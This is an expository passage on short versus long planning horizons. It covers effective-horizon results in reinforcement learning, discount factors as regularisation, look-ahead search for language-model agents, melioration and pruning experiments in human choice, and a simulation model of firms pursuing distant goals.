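To find out why random exploration works so often, Laidlaw and colleagues collected 155 problems in which chance plays no part. They took 67 from Atari games, 55 from a set of computer-generated games called Procgen, and 33 from small grid worlds. For each problem, they listed every state and calculated the exact values that learning programs normally have to estimate.

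The researchers first calculated each action's value under random play, which is the average total reward if the agent takes that action and then acts at random until the end. Then they checked whether an agent that always takes the action with the highest value under random play would behave optimally. Choosing actions this way is the same as planning with H = 1 and using the results of random play as the terminal value.

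It was optimal in 104 of the 155 problems. The researchers also ran PPO, a widely used learning program, for five million steps on each problem.

| Choosing by the values of random play | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 80 | 24 | 77% |
| Not optimal | 15 | 36 | 29% |

So PPO usually succeeded when random play was a good guide and usually failed when it wasn't. In the 24 failures in the first row, random play may rank the actions correctly but give them values too close together to tell apart in a reasonable number of tries.

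In the mountain example, random play can reveal a distant prize. Suppose there is no discounting and a climber who stops has given up for good. At camp 3, a climber who tosses a coin to decide whether to continue gains 16 half the time, so the camp is worth 8 under random play. By the same calculation, camp 2 is worth 2.5 and camp 1 is worth 0.25. The table shows the climb's estimated value from the base when the agent plans some stages and estimates the rest by random play.

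| Stages planned | Effort of these stages | Value of random play from there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The agent sets off if it plans three stages ahead, even though its plan doesn't include the last stage or the prize. If waiting is possible and γ is 0.9, planning one stage ahead is enough. Climbing from the base then scores 3.02, compared with 2.47 for staying, and climbing also scores higher than staying at every camp.

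Laidlaw and colleagues turn this idea into a measure. An agent tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m rounds of random play, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average result. With A actions to choose from in each state, the problem's *effective horizon* is the smallest value of

k + log_A(m)

that gives the agent at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. (This is not the same quantity as Hutter's effective horizon, described earlier.) The steps needed grow exponentially with this number instead of with the full length of the problem. For the climb in the table it is 3, because a single round of random play after three stages makes the climb look worthwhile half the time.

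If only one sequence of actions leads to a reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the sequence, since random play almost never finds it. A long delay alone doesn't make the effective horizon long. Suppose the agent receives nothing until the end, but the final reward equals the number of correct steps before the first mistake. Random play that starts with a correct step then earns more on average, so the effective horizon stays short however late the reward comes.

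For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. The learning programs PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million training steps to learn it, whereas a worst-case calculation based on all possible sequences gives about 10^25.

Across the problems that PPO solved, the learning time predicted from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual time. For DQN, the correlation was 0.74. The best competing measure, which counts how far ahead an agent must look and ignores all later rewards, reached 0.69 for PPO and 0.58 for DQN. Using the effective horizon to predict whether PPO would succeed at all gave the right answer in 86 per cent of problems, compared with 61 per cent for always predicting success. The researchers chose the best cut-off using the same problems, so the 86 per cent somewhat overstates how accurate the predictions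 would be on new ones.

The measure was less accurate at predicting the effect of shaping. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds and compared the predicted changes in learning time with the actual ones. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The competing measure reached 0.70 for DQN.

The 155 problems last between 10 and 200 steps. The researchers shortened some of them to keep the number of states manageable, so the count of 104 is weaker evidence about games with very long unrewarding stretches. On seven full-length Atari games, they also tested a simple program that learns by random play. It did better than both PPO and DQN in two games and better than one of them in three more.

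### Short horizons when data are scarce

An agent that has explored only a little has to plan with a model based on few observations, and that model will contain errors. A horizon that is too short for the real problem can then give better results than the correct one.

A planner chooses the plan that looks best in its model, and some plans look good only because the model is wrong. The more plans it compares, the more likely it is to pick one of these. With two possible actions per period, there are 8 three-period plans and 1,024 ten-period plans. Suppose each plan is bad but has a 1 per cent chance, independently of the others, of looking excellent by mistake. The chance that at least one looks excellent is about 8 per cent among the three-period plans and more than 99.99 per cent among the ten-period plans.

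Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, prove a similar result for the discount factor, γ. They fix the rewards and count the policies that could be optimal for at least one set of transition probabilities. When γ = 0, there is only one, the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state, unless rewards are tied. The number never falls as γ rises, and in nearly all cases it eventually reaches at least A^(S−2), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

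A low γ therefore rules out many policies before the agent looks at its data. Statisticians use simple models for the same reason, to avoid *overfitting*. A complicated model can fit chance patterns in a small sample and then predict new cases badly.

Let γ* be the discount factor by which we judge the result, and γ the possibly lower one that the agent plans with. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the agent has observed every action n times in every state, its loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

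R(γ* − γ) / [(1 − γ*)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAN/δ) / (2n)]

where N is the number of policies counted above. The first part is the loss from giving later rewards too little weight, and it disappears when γ equals γ*. The second part is the loss from errors in the model. It grows with γ and shrinks as the agent collects more data, so the best γ rises with the amount of data.

The formula is too loose for choosing a value of γ. With ten states, two actions, R = 1, γ* = 0.99 and 50 observations of each action in each state, its upper limit on the loss at 95 per cent confidence is never below about 99.5, while the largest possible loss is 100.

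In experiments, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size, with γ* at 0.99. For each one, they gave the planner between 5 and 50 ten-step records of random behaviour. The best γ for planning was below 0.7 on average and rose with the amount of data. *POMRL* (2022) also finds that more data make a longer horizon worthwhile.

An agent can use its data to choose γ, without knowing the best value in advance. In the same experiments, the researchers split the data into three parts, planned with two of them and tested the resulting plan on the third. Choosing γ by this test gave losses close to those of the best fixed γ at each sample size, whereas no single γ did well with both small and large samples.

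A similar effect appeared in a test with an accurate simulator. A planner had to guide a rover to valuable rocks, and it could simulate only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before each move. It did best when it looked an intermediate number of moves ahead, and this number rose as it ran more simulations. With few simulations, its estimates of later results were so unreliable that ignoring them helped.

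In these random problems, each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states out of ten, so a bad choice seldom has lasting effects and a low γ sacrifices little reward. On the mountain, however, an agent that plans with γ = 0.6 stays at the base and never reaches the prize, even with a perfect model. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise finds that the benefit of a low γ depends on the problem, including how evenly the data cover the states and how quickly the effects of the starting point fade.

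The horizon may also not need to be the same for every state. The method in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) estimates how much the model's errors build up around each state and adjusts the horizon to match, so the agent can look further ahead where its model is more accurate.

### Language models that choose step by step

Wang and colleagues largely removed the need to explore from their tests of language models, so that they could study planning separately. An agent answers a question by moving through a network of facts, for instance from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The researchers gave it a part of the network that was certain to contain a route to the answer, so missing information can't explain its failures.

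The experiments used three sets of questions (CWQ, WebQSP and GrailQA), two existing agent programs and four models: the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four models date from 2024, so the results don't show how well newer models plan.

The researchers compared four ways of choosing the next link. The step-by-step agent takes the link with the highest immediate score. Beam search keeps the eight best-scoring partial routes. The look-ahead agent simulates two steps for each link and adds up the same scores. The researchers' own method, FLARE, simulates 16 possible futures of up to three steps and has a language model judge each as a whole. It then takes one step and plans again.

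| Method | Correct answers, CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Fell for a trap at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| Two-step look-ahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% |

Looking two steps ahead beat choosing one step at a time in all 24 combinations of model, agent program and question set, by about 5 to 7 percentage points on average. This is the clearest evidence that foresight itself helps, because both methods use the same scores. FLARE also changes how the agent judges a future, so its larger gains can't be due to foresight alone. The smallest model with FLARE did better than GPT-4o choosing one step at a time in five of six comparisons.

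The last column calls for some caution because the researchers defined a trap as a first step with one of the highest immediate scores that leads to a dead end or a much longer route. This definition makes an agent that follows immediate scores likely to choose traps. A further test gives stronger evidence that the first step matters. When the researchers forced every agent to begin with a correct step, the methods performed about equally well, and when they forced them to begin with a trap, all of them failed.

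Agents that chose step by step also seldom recovered from mistakes. After their first wrong step, they found the answer 5.4 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent for two-step look-ahead and 29.7 per cent for FLARE.

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini on 200 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation in which an agent has to find and use objects. A standard step-by-step agent completed 61.3 per cent of the tasks on its own and 77.8 per cent with FLARE. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4 per cent without FLARE. The difference of 0.4 percentage points is less than one task in 200, so training may be able to replace much of the search an agent would otherwise do before each step.

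In the question-answering tests, agents using FLARE still sometimes failed, but now mainly because they searched too little, got stuck in loops or stopped before reaching the answer.

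## How people handle choices that must get worse first

People often accept a loss now for a larger gain later, such as by saving money or spending years training for a profession. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, the social theorist Jon Elster argues that this capacity distinguishes human choice from natural selection.

In Elster's simplified account of evolution, small mutations occur at random and spread only if they immediately benefit the organisms that carry them. A population therefore improves until every possible small change would make it worse, even if larger changes would produce a much better form. Elster calls this gradient climbing. His later book chapter *Myopia and Foresight* describes the same process in an earthworm that moves to any nearby spot damper than its own, and in a firm that adopts any similar routine that promises better results soon.

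People can do two things that gradient climbing rules out. They can wait, turning down an improvement to keep a better one available. Suppose a protein has form A, form B is better and form C is better still. A single mutation can turn A into B or C, but none can turn B into C. If B appears first, it spreads, and C can no longer arise. People can also use what Elster calls an indirect strategy, accepting a loss to make a later gain possible. Suppose instead that B is worse than A, and C can arise only from B. Then B never spreads and C never appears. The mountain is a problem of this kind. Elster's human examples are patents, which slow the use of present inventions to bring about more inventions later, and investment, which reduces consumption now to increase it later.

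Elster discusses several ways natural selection can sometimes get past a bad intermediate form. A spare copy of a gene can lose its function and later mutate into something better. A trait may also turn out to be useful for a new purpose. *Sex and Death* (Sterelny and Griffiths, 1999) uses the example of feathers, which in the usual account first kept animals warm and only later helped them fly. No generation had to be worse off for the sake of flight, and Sterelny and Griffiths agree with Elster that selection cannot favour a harmful trait because of benefits it would bring later. Elster leaves out genetic drift, in which a mutation spreads by chance alone.

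He replies that such exceptions depend on luck and do not amount to a general mechanism. He claims that, without specific evidence, we should not presume that an organism has reached the best possible form, but we can presume that people are able to look for the best overall course, so their failures to find it need an explanation. Present bias, discussed earlier, is one possible explanation, and experiments have tried to separate other explanations.

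### When the better-paying choice lowers later pay

The psychologist Richard Herrnstein used the term *melioration* for always choosing the option that currently gives more reward and ignoring how the choice affects later rewards. Rats and pigeons often do this. In a typical experiment they miss a quarter to a third of the rewards they could have had.

*Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier test on 17 people, published in 1986. Pressing either of two keys earned 2 cents and started a wait before the next press. The wait after key 1 was always two seconds shorter than the wait after key 2. But the more often a person had pressed key 1 in the last ten choices, the longer both waits became. Someone who always pressed key 1 would earn 67 per cent as much as someone who always pressed key 2.

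The participants had 100 practice choices and then ten minutes to earn money. Nobody found the best strategy, and all but one pressed key 1 more often than key 2. More than 40 per cent pressed key 1 at least nine times out of ten.

In the 1993 experiments, people operated an on-screen "money machine" that dropped a coin after each choice. Herrnstein and colleagues scored how close each person came to the best mix of choices, where 1 is the best mix and 0 is a mix as far from the best as melioration would be.

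In the first experiment, 64 people made 150 practice choices and then 400 paid ones. The design loosely imitates overwork. One option stands for work and the other for time at home, and both become less rewarding as the share of work rises. The average score was 0.74, so most people came fairly close to the best mix, and they improved during the session. They did better when pay depended on the last 6 choices (0.81) than when it depended on the last 20 (0.67). With the longer history, each choice has a smaller effect spread over more periods, so the effect is harder to notice.

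Another experiment, with 44 people, shows how much the form of the reward matters. For 24 of them, one option always delivered its coin two seconds sooner, but choosing it slowed the delivery of all coins. They chose it almost 80 per cent of the time, although the best strategy was to avoid it until the last few trials. For the other 20, the tempting option paid 0.3 cents more per coin, but choosing it lowered the value of all coins. They chose it only about 30 per cent of the time. Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that the coin values were easier to compare because they appeared on the screen as numbers, whereas people had to estimate the delays themselves.

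### Testing for impatience

The people who chose the faster coin may have known that it slowed down later coins but been too impatient to resist it. Herrnstein and colleagues tested this with 64 people, who each did the delay task twice. They gained a cent for every coin in one session and lost a cent for every coin in the other.

When coins bring a loss, the best strategy is to always choose the faster coin, because this slows down all later coins and so makes coins fall as rarely as possible. An impatient person who only wants the next coin to drop would therefore do badly when gaining coins and well when losing them. Someone who looks only at the current delays would choose wrongly in both cases, taking the faster coin when gaining and the slower one when losing.

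| Delay depends on | Average score when gaining coins | Average score when losing coins |
|---|---|---|
| Last 3 choices | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Last 10 choices | 0.15 | 0.26 |

People did slightly better when losing coins, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. With a history of ten choices, they did badly in both sessions. Impatience can therefore explain only a small part of the failure.

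However, the experiment can't distinguish a short horizon from ignorance of how choices affect later delays. A person with H = 1 compares only the current delays, so they make the same two mistakes whether or not they know about this effect.

### Can melioration be rational?

Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, argue that ignorance is a sufficient explanation. They used a version of the task known as the Harvard game, in which each choice brings either 2 cents or nothing. Let n be the number of times a person has chosen the better long-run option in the last ten choices. The chances of a reward are

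better long-run option: (2/3) × n/10

tempting option: 1/3 + (2/3) × n/10

The tempting option always adds 1/3 to the chance of an immediate reward. But compared with the other option, it lowers n by 1 for the next ten choices, which subtracts 1/15 from the chance of a reward each time. The total loss is 2/3 of a reward, twice the immediate gain. Over 800 choices, always taking the tempting option earns $5.33 on average, while always taking the other earns $10.67.

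Someone who knew these rules would not need to look far ahead. The losses equal the gain after five further choices, so an agent with H = 7 takes the better option. In the experiment, seven choices took about 24 seconds. An agent that counts the whole future but discounts it would take the tempting option only if γ were below about 0.869 per choice, a rate that halves the weight of a reward about every 17 seconds. Ordinary impatience about money is much weaker than that, and participants were paid only at the end anyway.

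Sims and colleagues tested 12 students. The students knew they could win between about $5 and $11, but not how their choices affected the rewards. They chose the option that was better in the long run 46.4 per cent of the time and earned $7.72 on average. Seven clearly favoured the tempting option and three the better one. On average, they didn't improve over the 800 choices.

To see what the students could have learned, the researchers built a program that updates its estimates by the rules of probability, and gave it each student's choices and rewards. The program was not told how many past choices affected the rewards, or how. After 400 choices, for about half the students, it estimated that always taking the tempting option would bring the most reward. Students whose experience gave more support to the better option, by the program's estimates, chose it more often over the next 100 trials.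 The correlation was between 0.5 and 0.9 for most of the experiment.

People get misleading evidence because of how they sample the options. For someone who picks at random, n stays at about 5, so the tempting option pays two times out of three and the other one time in three. To see the benefit of the better option, a person has to choose it many times in a row and compare the results with a long run of the tempting one. Random picking produces ten better choices in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. When the program chose at random, it needed more than 20,000 trials to learn which option was better in the long run, which the researchers estimated would take close to 24 hours in the laboratory. When it usually repeated its last choice, it learned the rewards accurately in roughly the time the students had.

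Melioration alone therefore doesn't prove that someone is irrational, though the students may still have been. The program allows for a very wide range of possible rules, whereas people might reasonably guess that only the number of recent choices of each kind matters. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that such a guess would speed up learning, although even a program that started with it needed several thousand trials. They also don't claim that the students explored in the best way. Someone on course to earn $7.72 who knows that $11 is possible has a reason to try something different, and the program's starting assumptions don't include that information.

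However, knowing that they are falling short may not be enough to make people choose better. In *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, Neth, Sims and Gray gave participants frequent feedback on what they could expect to earn and what the best strategy would earn. The researchers expected this to help, but 19 of 22 participants still clearly favoured the option that paid more on each trial and less overall. Participants could see how much they were losing but not which choices to change. The task was a variant of one with the same trade-off in Tunney and Shanks's *A re‐examination of melioration and rational choice* (2002).

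### What cues and instructions show

If ignorance is the main cause, people should do better when the task is easier to understand. In 2009, Todd Gureckis and Bradley Love tested this by giving people cues to the hidden state, the number n. Sims and colleagues report that such cues, for example a row of indicator lights showing n, helped people find the better long-run option. The cues don't change the rewards or the delays, so a person who simply cares too little about later rewards would have no reason to choose differently. The improvement is therefore good evidence that part of the problem was not knowing the state.

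A cue helps only if people understand it. In their first experiment, Herrnstein and colleagues showed half of the people an arrow that indicated their recent mix of choices, but didn't tell them what controlled it. The arrow had no significant effect on the final scores.

Explicit instructions on how to earn the most also helped in the 1993 experiments, but only partly. Other studies that gave people more information never eliminated melioration, and one concluded that people may have a basic tendency to take immediate rewards even when they know better. Sims and colleagues can reply that partial hints still leave a lot to learn. To separate short-sightedness from ignorance, experimenters would have to explain the whole rule and check that people had understood it.

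Differences between people don't establish why they choose the tempting option either. In one study that Sims and colleagues discuss, people who scored higher for impulsivity chose it more often, which suggests that they cared more about immediate rewards. But if impulsive people switch between options more, they would also learn less about the task, and would choose the tempting option even if they cared just as much about their final earnings. In another study, people favoured immediate rewards more when they had to remember something else at the same time, which suggests that limited memory contributes.

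*Strategies using recent feedback lead to matching or maximising behaviours* (2018) largely replicated earlier results in an extension of the Harvard game. It then showed participants their own past choices and rewards.

### Plans that stop at a large loss

*Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) comes closer to separating poor planning from ignorance of the task, because its participants understood the task well enough to plan several moves ahead. In the experiment, 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. Each box had two exits, and every move brought a known gain or loss. On each trial, a participant started in a random box and made between two and eight moves, trying to get the highest total. Eight moves allow 256 possible sequences, too many to check one by one.

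Huys and colleagues suspected that people simplify the problem by *pruning*, which means they stop imagining a sequence when they come to a large loss. Suppose one sequence brings a loss of 70 and then a gain of 140, and another brings a loss of 20 and then a gain of 20. The totals are 70 and 0. Someone who stops at the large loss compares −70 with 0 and picks the worse sequence.

This differs from a fixed horizon because the size of a loss determines where the calculation ends. Suppose a climber on the mountain can plan five periods ahead but stops counting at any stage that takes 4 units of effort or more. The calculation ends at the last stage, just before the prize, so the climber stays at the base. If each of the four stages took 2.5 units, the same climber would count the prize and climb.

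The researchers divided the volunteers into three groups that differed only in the size of the large loss. The largest gain was always 140. With a loss of 140, pruning did not lower the best total a volunteer could reach, because there was always an equally good sequence that avoided the large loss. Pruning did lower that total with a loss of 100, and lowered it most with a loss of 70. If people pruned only when it did not hurt their results, they should have pruned less in those two groups.

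Huys and colleagues fitted several models of planning to the volunteers' choices. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated chance that they would stop planning ahead, which is called pruning, was higher after a large loss than after other outcomes. This chance did not seem to differ between the groups, since allowing it to differ didn't improve the model enough to justify the added complexity. The researchers therefore describe pruning as a reflex, like that of pigeons that keep pecking a light that predicts food even when pecking cancels the food. But each group had only 15 or 16 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between them.

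Ignorance probably does not explain these choices. A model that examines every sequence to the end predicted 77 per cent of them, even though on half the trials participants had to commit to the whole sequence before making a move. The best model, which includes pruning, predicted 91 per cent. Participants also accepted a large loss at the start of a three-move plan to reach a larger gain afterwards, but tended to avoid the same loss when it came later in a five-move plan.

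They might instead have considered the whole sequence and avoided losses because they disliked them so much. To make a loss of 100 followed by a gain of 140 look as bad as a loss of 100 alone, someone would have to count the loss as 240. The estimates suggest that people gave losses only about 1.4 times the weight of equal gains. Pruning still improved the model after the researchers allowed for this extra weight on losses.

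Participants also made a mistake that resembles using a bad terminal value. One box often led to a large gain, but only if they had another move left. With a single move remaining, they still went there about 40 per cent of the time, losing 20 when the other exit would have gained 20. They seem to have learned that the box was usually a good place to be, and went there even when they had no move left to collect the gain.

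Volunteers with more symptoms of depression tended to prune more, although all were healthy and their symptoms were mild. The researchers had also expected a link with neuroticism, a personality trait that raises the risk of depression, but didn't find one. They suggest that the brain chemical serotonin may play a part in pruning. A later study, *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, extends the research to people with depression, but it included no chemical measurements, so it cannot test the serotonin suggestion directly.

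### A model of firms that step back to reach a goal

Managers may know where they want their firm to be in several years and still judge each decision mainly by its immediate results. Albert and Menon (2020) model such firms in *Myopic Search and Temporally Distant Goals*. Each firm faces 12 yes-or-no choices, such as whether an airline serves meals or uses a city's main airport. How well one choice works depends on the others. For example, meals are worth more on long flights than on short ones. A firm that improves one choice at a time can therefore end up with a combination that no single change improves, even though changing several choices would produce a better one.

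In every period, the firm takes as its goal the best combination within a certain number of changes. It then picks one choice at random and considers reversing it. The firm gives both its present combination and the changed one a score:

present performance + γ^d × performance of the goal

d is the number of changes still needed to reach the goal. The firm adopts the combination with the higher score. This resembles planning with H = 1 and a terminal value that rises as the firm gets closer to its goal. Albert and Menon write γ as 1 − m and call m the firm's temporal myopia.

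Suppose a firm performs at 0.70 and has a goal worth 0.80 that is three changes away. One change would lower its performance to 0.63 but bring it within two changes of the goal. With γ = 0.6, staying scores 0.70 + 0.6³ × 0.80, or about 0.87, and changing scores 0.63 + 0.6² × 0.80, or about 0.92. The firm therefore makes the change, which Albert and Menon call a *stepping-stone* decision. More generally, the firm accepts such a change if the immediate drop is smaller than the rise in the goal's discounted value.

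| γ | Largest drop the firm accepts to get one change closer | Largest gain it refuses to avoid getting one change further away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.058 |
| 0.6 | 0.115 | 0.069 |
| 0.3 | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.3, the goal counts for too little when it is three changes away. With γ = 0.9, it counts for a lot, but almost as much from three changes away as from two, so the firm sees little benefit in getting closer. With γ = 1, distance makes no difference, so the firm chooses by present performance alone, as it would with γ = 0.

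The last column matters because an immediate improvement can lead a firm away from its goal. In an example from Albert and Menon's slides, a firm performs at 0.50 and has a goal of 0.65 three changes away. It could rise to 0.53 immediately but would then be four changes from the goal. With γ = 0.9, the present combination scores 0.974 and the alternative 0.956, so the firm turns down the improvement, but it accepts when γ = 0.1.

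Albert and Menon simulated at least 500 firms for each setting, giving each firm its own randomly generated performance values. When every choice interacted with all the others, firms did best with γ = 0.6 and goals up to three changes away. To see which decisions mattered, the researchers then stopped these firms from either refusing immediate improvements or making stepping-stone decisions.

| | All decisions allowed | No refusals | No stepping-stone decisions |
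|---|---|---|---|
| Final performance as a share of the best possible | 91.8% | 90.9% | 82.8% |
| Firms that reached their goal | 61% | 51% | 17% |
| Periods until the firm stopped changing | 26.8 | 52.1 | 10.8 |
| Changes made | 4.0 | 12.6 | 1.5 |

Without stepping-stone decisions, firms ended up no better than those that ignored the future completely. Firms that couldn't refuse an improvement did almost as well as before, but took twice as long, because they had to keep backing out of combinations they would otherwise have avoided.

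More distant goals generally led to worse results in these complex problems, although the goals were better. A single change raises the discounted value of a distant goal very little, so the gain seldom outweighs an immediate drop in performance. When the choices interacted less, firms did better with somewhat longer horizons and a higher γ. When the choices hardly interacted, neither the horizon nor γ made much difference, since single improvements usually lead to a good combination.

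Albert and Menon conclude that reaching long-term goals in complex problems requires some discounting, but this conclusion depends on their scoring rule, which counts the goal once, at a value that depends only on its distance. A firm that added up its performance over many future periods would have a reason to reach a better combination soon even without discounting (γ = 1), because it would benefit from that combination for longer.

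The study is a model and provides no evidence from real firms. Its firms know exactly how well every combination within their range would perform, which managers rarely do, and their environment stays the same while they work towards a goal. As a real case, Albert and Menon cite a study of Nokia, where managers pushed for new phones with an outdated operating system to raise short-term sales, although they knew the system couldn't compete for long. Albert and Menon also suggest predictions that researchers could test on real firms, for instance that more short-term-oriented firms survive in industries where decisions interact strongly.
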